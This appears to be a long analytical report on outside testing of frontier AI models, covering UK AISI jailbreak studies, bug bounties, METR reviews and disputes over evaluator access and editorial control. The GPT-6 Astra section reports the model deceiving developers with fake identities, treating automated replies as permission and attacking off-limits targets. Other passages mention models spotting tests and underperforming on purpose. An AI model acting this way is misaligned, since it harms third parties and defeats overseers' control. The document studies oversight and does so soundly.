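The Frontier Model Forum concludes that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" a developer's own work. It describes three things outsiders can do.

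- They can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning. For example, they might ask whether a biology quiz measures the ability to make a weapon or just general knowledge of microbes.
- They can apply their own methods to see whether the developer's conclusion still holds. This includes attacks on the safeguards.
- They can supplement the staff with specialists or extra hands during a busy period.

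The Forum also lists drawbacks. To repeat a test, outsiders need a nearly identical model and every prompt and scoring rule. People who review only the design of a test won't notice mistakes in how the developer ran it, and those who review documents may learn how the developer intended its safeguards to work rather than how they work in practice.

The Forum's main conclusion is not very controversial, since hardly anyone wants developers to stop testing, but its qualifications are more so. It recommends outside assessment "where appropriate", which in practice leaves the developer to decide when that is, and it would let a sufficiently independent team inside the company do some of the work. Zenko might accept the use of an internal team, because he thought a good red team should be detached enough to be objective but close enough to understand the organisation. *Frontier AI Auditing* insists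 on third parties. An internal team could correct for colleagues' blind spots, but it couldn't do much to reassure members of the public who don't trust the company.

### UK AISI's attacks on safeguards

UK AISI has examined more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested. The jailbroken models gave forbidden answers roughly as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

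UK AISI took two leading models, released six months apart, and timed how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for the older model and more than seven hours for the newer one, about 40 times as long. This suggests that the newer safeguards made an attacker's work much harder, though two models are too few to show a trend. A novice would probably have needed much longer for either model, and the forbidden answers a jailbreak produces aren't necessarily correct or usable.

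The developer of the older model could have known about its flaw, because the testers used an attack that was already public. The testers had to invent an attack for the newer model, so its developer presumably didn't know about that flaw. UK AISI doesn't name either model, so the public can't check whether these jailbreaks still work. But it shares findings with developers, and developers, including OpenAI in 2025, have fixed some flaws as a result.

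Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find online still worked on some recent systems. UK AISI thinks the difference between systems depends mostly on how much effort each company puts into its defences. When it plotted models' scores on a difficult science test against their resistance to attack, it found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, so differences in ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance). Customers therefore can't assume that a more capable model is better protected. Developers rarely attack one another's safeguards and publish the results, so the public would be unlikely to learn this without outside testers.

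The seven-hour figure may already be an outdated measure of how strong the best safeguards are. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### GPT-6 Astra

In UK AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra, one result was hard to predict from the developer's own tests, and another mostly confirmed the developer's findings.

In a simulated security exercise before GPT-6 Astra's release, UK AISI watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people rely on. Some of the simulated software was off limits. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra created fake identities to deceive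 software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

UK AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked targets on the simulated internet.

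OpenAI's system card is more favourable. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, and OpenAI concluded that Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope. In UK AISI's exercise, Astra made unauthorised attacks at more than four times Sol's rate. Both results can be right, because ordinary coding work seldom gives a model reason to attack other people's software. Someone who read only OpenAI's figures would have expected Astra to do better than Sol in UK AISI's exercise too.

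After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI knew that its models could behave in this general way, and UK AISI drew on earlier incidents when it designed the exercise. It is unclear whether OpenAI had measured this particular tendency in Astra. UK AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI designed to block such attacks, so customers were better protected than the 29.2% suggests. But those filters don't remove the tendency, and Help Net Security reports no change to the model itself. Astra may also have detected that the exercise was a simulation, which could bias the result in either direction. For example, a model might attack more freely when it detects that nobody can get hurt.

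Outsiders added less to what was known about Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI had already decided that the model met its "Critical" threshold, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for Sol. This agrees with OpenAI's conclusion, and Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation.

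In December 2026, UK AISI published a more demanding test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network in which the builders had deliberately left no route for an attacker. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. A typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra. With GPT-6.2 Astra, it cost $168 and took about 15 hours.

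These figures help people who defend networks, but they came three months after GPT-6 Astra's release and again supported what OpenAI had said. They also measure an ability, not a flaw that the developer could simply repair. The conditions favoured the models, because UK AISI had switched off their safeguards and one of Windows' protections, and nobody was defending the network. A mistake in the router's settings made the test easier than UK AISI intended by letting the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Outsiders' tests also need checking, for safety as well as accuracy. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes another of its tests, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

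### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Outsiders can also test a developer's argument. Anthropic writes risk reports explaining why it believes its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. METR (2025) first reviewed a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might commit sabotage.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.6, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report, and received a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's own misbehaviour was "very low but not negligible", but had two major objections to Anthropic's reasoning.

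One concern in METR's review was that Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour might not be sensitive enough. The model may have recognised some of the tests, and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. Some of METR's examples came from internal testing, so people at Anthropic may have known about them even though the main assessment had not caught them. METR recommended further investigation, and its review doesn't describe a fix.

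The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic relied mainly on a small staff survey, which METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined more closely. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%.

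Five of the 16 participants first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but did not contact the participants whose answers were more reassuring. METR had no reason to think anyone had strongly pressured the five, but warned that such follow-ups could bias answers in one direction. Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

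Anthropic had the original answers, so it could have noticed this mistake, but readers of its report could not. METR expected the company to correct the wording and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption. The flaws in the survey's design were harder to fix afterwards. METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%.

In private correspondence, Anthropic also told METR about problems that were not in its sabotage report. An automated scan for bad incentives had failed to run on 4% of the training environments, although people then did a basic check of those. An experiment on the model's ability to carry out secret side tasks had methodological flaws, and probably made the model look more capable than it was. Anthropic already knew about both problems, and METR's questions helped make them public.

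METR's reviews were useful even though it ended up agreeing with Anthropic's main conclusions. It agreed partly because of other evidence, including its own tests and the months in which the public had used Opus 4.6 without any sign of the feared abilities. METR says it would "likely disagree" with the conclusion of the original report on automated research if it had only the evidence in that report. A new model has no record of public use when its developer decides whether to release it, so the developer's reasoning has to be good enough without one.

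These reviews came too late to affect the release of Opus 4.6. They also depend on somebody asking for them. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 report but did not.

### What bug bounties have found

A bug bounty can recruit far more testers than a developer could sensibly employ. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two such tests of the company's filters. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. However, the prototype wasn't ready for customers because it refused too many harmless requests.

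Anthropic revised the filters and let the public attack them for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying. Four got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them using a universal jailbreak. The company paid out $55,000, about $15 per hour of attack, and most participants earned nothing.

The second programme showed that the first had given only limited reassurance. Comparing the two isn't a clean test of whether more people find more flaws, because the filters changed in between. Anthropic presumably didn't know about the universal jailbreak beforehand, or it would have blocked it. The company put a later version of the filters on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but that alone doesn't prove it had closed every route the winners used.

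Bounties attract many kinds of people but usually pay for only one kind of result, so they may still miss many kinds of problems. A participant who noticed that the model gave poor medical advice to elderly people would have had no reason to spend time on it, because only answers to the forbidden questions counted.

### Audits, drug trials and aircraft

Supporters of outside testing often compare AI with industries where someone other than the maker must be satisfied that a product is safe or a statement is true. In some of these industries, the company still does much of the testing.

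| What people check | Who does most of the checking | Who decides what is good enough | What happens if it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| A listed company's accounts | An outside accounting firm, which the company pays | Bodies that set accounting and auditing standards | The auditor can refuse to approve the accounts, which may frighten investors |
| A new drug | The drug company and the hospitals and contractors it pays | A regulator, which reviews the trial data | The regulator can refuse to let the company sell it |
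| A new airliner | The manufacturer, under a regulator's supervision | A regulator, through published safety rules | The regulator can refuse a certificate |
| A frontier AI model | The developer, with outsiders it invites | Usually the developer | Usually the developer decides |

Hatheway cites drug trials as a case where "we don't rely on companies to evaluate their own risks", but drug companies run most of their own trials. The results are credible because the company must define success in advance and patients are assigned to treatments at random. Where possible, neither patients nor doctors know who received the drug. The regulator's own staff can then reanalyse the data and inspect the hospitals. The comparison therefore supports outside control over methods and decisions more than having outsiders run every test.

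Aircraft certification shows what can go wrong when a regulator relies too heavily on the manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. A congressional investigation found in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software from the FAA. The FAA could have refused to certify the plane, but it didn't know enough to judge well whether it should.

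Financial audits have failed even when the auditor came from outside the company. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it. Enron had been hiding its debts, and it collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

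AI testing lacks several of the conditions that make these systems work. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that frontier model testing has no technical standards, which makes assessors' results difficult to compare. METR also lacked a clear standard with Opus 4.6, because Anthropic had not said what kind or amount of misbehaviour would count against its claim that the model had no dangerous goals.

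Financial auditors and regulators can also demand documents, while most AI testers depend on individual contracts with developers for access. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance, and only at the highest could auditors rule out major deception by the company. It says the top two levels are not yet feasible.

An AI product also changes faster than a drug or an airliner, so the paper warns that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Unlike a drug, a model may also be able to detect that it is being tested. Doctors use dummy pills to keep patients in a trial from knowing whether they are getting the drug, but AI testers have no equally reliable way to hide a test from a model.

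Some of these conditions depend on unfinished research, but others, such as letting outsiders see the full results of a test, do not.

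## How independent are the outside testers whom developers invite?

Most outside testers whom developers invite are only partly independent. They usually choose their own methods and draw their own conclusions, but the developer decides whether to invite them, what to show them and, under many contracts, what they may publish. The terms improved in autumn 2026, more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, though both companies still pick their testers.

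To judge any such arrangement, it helps to ask who selects the tester, who pays, what the tester may see, how long the tester has, and who controls publication. Good answers to some of these questions don't make up for a bad answer to another. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined who designed the evaluations in twelve African AI evaluation projects and, separately, who controlled the money, computing power and model access they needed. Evaluators who controlled only the design never had more than partial independence. Even a well-funded tester is in a similar position, because it can design any test it likes but can't run it on an unreleased model until the developer provides access.

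### The AEF-1 standard and SecureBio's four days

AEF-1, a voluntary standard from 2025, sets out "minimum operating conditions" for an outside evaluation. Its lead author, Conrad Stosz, works at the testing organisation Transluce and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. As Adan and colleagues summarise the standard, testers need four things:

- access to the model, which means at least the freedom to ask it anything and ideally a view of its internals;
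- enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests;
- enough time to be thorough;
- control over the scope of the test, the methods and the way they present the results.

Testers who adopt AEF-1 also answer questions about the conditions they tested under and their conflicts of interest. Nobody enforces AEF-1, and it does not help organisations that developers never invite. Its main value so far is that readers can find out when testing conditions were poor.

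SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, made such a disclosure about GPT-6 Astra. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with the model before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then received only four business days (six calendar days). Under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, and UK AISI allows one to two weeks for its quick automated tests alone.

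The test's short length matters most where SecureBio's staff saw nothing alarming, because they may have had no time to try a better prompt, fix a fault in their own software or follow up an odd answer. A developer that quotes a reassuring result without saying how many days the test lasted makes the result sound stronger than it is. Stosz told NPR that transparency in the field is "quite poor overall right now".

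Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside testers often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, and he expects this to get worse. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has given testers little time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Some assessments, though, have lasted more than 20 business days.

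### Who selects the testers, and who pays them

Developers have few testers to choose from. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Even so, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says the companies "have all the bargaining power". A tester needs access to the model to do its work, but a company can usually release the model without that tester's report.

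A developer that dislikes a tester's report can invite somebody else next time. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so.

In the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research first had two days at OpenAI, which grew to six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments, and OpenAI redacted non-public information. The researchers stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But the hope of future access can affect a report even if the developer never orders a change. The researchers said they had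 worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

Payment can bias outside testers. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, as money, free use of its models or both, though some decline it. OpenAI says that payment never depends on the results. That policy rules out paying for a favourable result, but a firm that relies on such contracts still has an incentive to please the developer so that it is hired again.

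METR states in *Featured Research*, on its website, that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others have given it access to their models and tokens to run them. Donors and other funders can replace a fee, and METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but they can't provide access to an unreleased model. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledges that its work with non-public models and its use of AI products without paying the full cost "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies".

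METR also discloses personal ties. It shares a research centre, Constellation, with some AI company employees, and some people directly involved in the evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company staff. METR has recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs "required skills and potential bias". Robin Bloomfield, a British safety specialist who has worked on nuclear power and AI, told NPR that such overlaps are hard to avoid because people with the right expertise have probably crossed paths during their careers. He is probably right, given how small the field is. A rule against any personal connection would exclude many qualified people, but a testing organisation can at least keep someone from assessing a partner's or close friend's project.

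### How more access reduces missed dangers

In their January 2026 paper on outside access, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels that combine access to the model with information about it.

| Access level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read answers (black-box access) | A minimum | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
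| AL2 | Also see some of the internals, such as the probabilities of possible next words (grey-box access) | A substantial amount | A release with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Examine the internals in full and train the model further (white-box access) | Comprehensive information | A step-change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the test |

Their main argument for higher levels of access is that testers would get fewer false negatives, where a test fails to reveal a dangerous ability that the model has. False negatives can have several causes, and different kinds of access help with each.

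Testers can miss a dangerous answer through bad luck. Suppose a model gives such an answer once in every 1,000 tries. A tester who asks 300 times has about a 74% chance of never seeing it (0.999³⁰⁰). A tester who can see the model's word probabilities can instead write out the answer and multiply the probabilities the model assigned to each successive word to get the chance of the whole answer. This only works for wording the tester has thought of, so it complements ordinary questioning.

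A model may also refuse to answer or do badly on purpose, and a tester who sees only a poor answer can't tell whether the model lacks the ability. The model's written reasoning may show that it had the answer but didn't give it, and a version without refusals may give it. With white-box access, testers can also train the model on the task or attack it through its internal activity, which Charnock and colleagues report is more effective than prompts alone.

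The last cause is testing the wrong thing. Outsiders who can read the developer's results and methods can check whether its staff left out a subject or set a danger threshold too high. More time and information should also reduce false alarms, because testers can rerun a surprising result before they report it.

However, the access levels don't cover who chose the testers or whether they may publish. A team with AL3 access could find a serious danger but have no right to tell anyone outside the company.

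### The older contracts

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. One of them requires the tester to submit any publication to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing". OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause does not limit it to those reasons. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports after such a review.

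OpenAI also defines confidential information broadly, to include anything a tester produces with a model version that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. That presumably allows a tester to write about the public version after its release, but OpenAI never releases most checkpoints or the helpful-only versions that reveal dangerous abilities most clearly. Results from those versions stay secret unless OpenAI agrees otherwise. One excerpt ends the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets. Another makes the terms of the contract confidential, so a tester who signed it would need OpenAI's consent even to explain the restrictions.

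A tester under such a contract is an outside tester but is not independent as defined here, even if both parties are honest.

### The pledges of September 2026

Embedded evaluators were supposed to improve on this. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) identify the first trials of the idea at AI companies as METR's three weeks inside Anthropic in March 2026 and the Hugging Face investigation that summer. They expect embedded evaluators to understand a developer's internal systems better than evaluators who only have access to a model, and to be able to follow up on surprises.

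METR and Redwood piloted an embedded review of OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers couldn't independently reveal that it had done so.

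On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". The same day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give outside evaluators "employee-like access". A few days later, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

More than 100 researchers and practitioners, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, responded on 18 September with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with the developer. They also ask for several evaluation organisations at each company, so that readers can see where experts disagree. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board, and should be protected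 from lawsuits and loss of funding if their findings are unwelcome. Developers should redact only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and should do so within a time limit. The signatories also want evaluators to have access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, with exceptions for data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator does not seem to meet the condition about other business. In mid-September it named Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will do the work. Accenture also has a commercial relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote businesses' use of Anthropic's AI tools. NPR found no mention of the possible conflict in either company's press release, and Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment. A firm that earns money when companies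 adopt Claude has a reason not to publish anything that would put them off. Arthur Andersen's consulting work for Enron raised a similar worry. Accenture could keep the two teams apart, but readers would need to know that it had done so.

### The argument over editorial control

In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that, as of 5 October, both companies still wanted strict editorial control. One of these people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October.

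Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said the description was not accurate for all its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

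These replies leave less disagreement than first appears. Anthropic admits that it wants approval rights over newcomers, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's pledge unless he meant only experienced evaluators. OpenAI's description of its standard practice doesn't fit the summer's monitoring review, in which METR and Redwood had no independent right to disclose redactions. It also differs from the 2025 contract excerpts, although OpenAI may have changed its terms since.

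Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

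Anthropic gives outside evaluators one of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, which includes SecureBio, investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The top tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only evaluator in it so far. Anthropic has said it will consider moving SecureBio up after its current review.

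Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its system to bank supervision, in which the regulator's examiners work inside the largest banks. The comparison holds for access, but a bank doesn't choose its examiners or decide which of them deserve promotion to a higher tier. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that Anthropic itself considers the comparison imperfect.

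Since the announcement, METR has published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, one on 20 October and one on 5 November. METR had reviewed earlier reports under older terms, so the new reviews don't show how much the new access contributed. A better test of the agreement will come when METR wants to publish something Anthropic would much rather keep private.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

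Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The dispute over their dismissal is partly about how employees may talk to outside testers.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected three of its researchers of leaking information about the internal design of its models to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal messages to the outside researcher to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

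OpenAI says that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. It has also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

The researchers believe the official reasons were a pretext. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual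 property. The three told the Journal that nobody had explained in writing what they had mishandled.

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. Disappearing messages could point to a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. OpenAI may also have reasons not to describe a leaked secret in public. Either way, an employee who doesn't know which disclosures were forbidden will probably say less to the next evaluator. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three warned that their former colleagues were already afraid to speak, and urged the company to keep working with outsiders. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

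The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end its work with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR.

### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI gave each assessor a different job. The descriptions below come from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the passages of OpenAI's announcement that Mowshowitz quotes.

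- Apollo Research is to examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. The two have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce is to look for gaps in the tests that OpenAI uses after post-training to check its models' behaviour.
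- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, is to help monitor and debug training runs.

Goodfire's task looks more like consulting than independent assessment, because it writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is still awkward for Goodfire to assess a company that might buy it.

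The terms for Apollo are the most detailed. They are set out here beside METR's terms at Anthropic and the signatories' requests.

| Question | Signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators see? | What senior staff doing similar work can see, except data belonging to customers and other third parties | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, data and records, which OpenAI may withhold for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
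| Which staff can they talk to? | Relevant staff, candidly and one-to-one | Employees, who may share information as with a colleague, apart from the excluded subjects | Employees on an approved list; evaluators must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| What can the developer redact? | Only what it must to protect critical interests, in a process with a time limit | Material in narrow categories agreed beforehand | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

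A team of six from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. The team can publish what it learns in conversation with an employee only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours but also gives the company some influence over evidence that only employees can provide.

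Critics mostly object to the limits on access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She argues that employees tell outside researchers what they are missing. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the assessors' teams. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October.

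OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Altman's promise of employee-like access remains unfulfilled, since an ordinary employee can read Slack and talk to colleagues without asking the company first. The promise of editorial independence has been better kept. Apollo Research can publish an unfavourable conclusion and explain how a redaction affects it, which METR and Redwood could not do after the summer's monitoring review. Apollo also influenced the scope of its work, since the four claims it will assess are almost the same as those it proposed on 1 October. But Apollo argued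 in late September that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, and by mid-November it had accepted less. It may have judged that four months of limited access were worth more than holding out for better terms.

Anthropic has come closer to meeting its own pledge, at least with METR. SecureBio still needs approval to publish, so it does not have the freedom that Amodei described.

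### Which restrictions does secrecy justify?

Developers give several reasons for keeping information from testers or the public. Details of a weak safeguard could help criminals. Rivals could benefit from knowing how a model works or how much computing power it took to train. Evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry ideas between them. Customer data and developers' communications with their lawyers also need protection.

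These concerns are serious, and testers can be attacked. METR disclosed in August 2026 that thieves had stolen a key to its account for public models and that attackers had later probed its systems. It believes they obtained no sensitive information.

Many restrictions are reasonable given these risks. Evaluators can work on company computers that stay in the building, sign confidentiality agreements, and wait before taking a job at a rival. If they find a hole in a safeguard, they can leave the technical details out of the public report until the developer has fixed it. They seldom need to read customers' private messages or the company's legal advice.

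Other measures to protect secrets would hinder evaluation more. According to Reuters, the companies have discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators at work. That is a reasonable way to protect trade secrets, but an engineer is unlikely to criticise a manager while a company observer listens. The companies have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This seems fair for individual researchers, but applying it to whole organisations would prevent comparisons between developers like those METR made in its study of internal agents, in a field with only a few dozen organisations. METR already keeps its team at Anthropic separate, so that even colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see the team's work.

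Secrecy is a poor reason for Anthropic to have the right to approve the whole report. It has agreed to rely only on narrow redactions to keep METR's six insiders from publishing its secrets, so it is hard to see why it needs a veto over the report from SecureBio, which sees far less. Anthropic may want one partly because SecureBio writes about biological weapons, where a careless sentence could do harm, and because it has had less time to learn whether it can trust a newer partner. But Anthropic could redact dangerous passages and use comments to correct mistakes.

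Developers have even less reason to stop testers from saying that a redaction exists. Such a statement can give away very little. At the start of its report on internal agents at four developers, for example, METR states that the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions except where the text notes it. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators always indicate whether a redaction is material. They also acknowledge that developers may fear the discovery of improprieties that could damage their reputation or lead to lawsuits. That fear is understandable, but it can't justify a redaction, because finding improprieties is part of an evaluator's job. Nor does secrecy explain why SecureBio had four days instead of 20, since a tester trusted with a secret for four days could presumably keep it for a month.

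Model architecture, the basic design of the model, is the hardest case. Anthropic withholds it even from METR because a leak would be damaging and METR may also work with competitors. Clubic reports that Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. But architecture can matter a great deal to safety. The researchers OpenAI dismissed had warned colleagues about possible new designs that might make models more capable but harder to understand or control. An evaluator who didn't know a developer had adopted such a design could misjudge how far to trust the model's written reasoning. A developer could tell a few evaluators whether a new design makes the reasoning harder to monitor, and let them check the claim, without sharing the full design.

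## What may an ethical hacker test without an invitation?

Anyone with an account can attack a released model, but the developer's terms of service usually forbid it. Researchers who do so anyway choose their own methods, take no money from the developer and submit no draft for approval, so they are more independent than most invited testers. But they have no contract to protect them, so the developer can close their accounts, and they may worry about a lawsuit.

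### Lost accounts

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) examined the policies of seven AI developers and found that the terms for popular systems banned jailbreaks and other ways of getting past a model's restrictions, even for research. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research. It also says that Midjourney suspended people most often and that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

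The paper gives few details, to protect the researchers' anonymity, except about Reid Southen, an artist and co-author who helped show that Midjourney's model could reproduce other people's images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Such suspensions can soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

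Losing an account can also stop a researcher's other work. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who, to avoid this, choose milder attacks or share sensitive findings only with close contacts. Their evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had gone ahead with safety research, so it can't show how many others gave up. Much of the research had focused on Meta's Llama 2, partly because people could download the model and test it without risking an account.

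### Lawsuits

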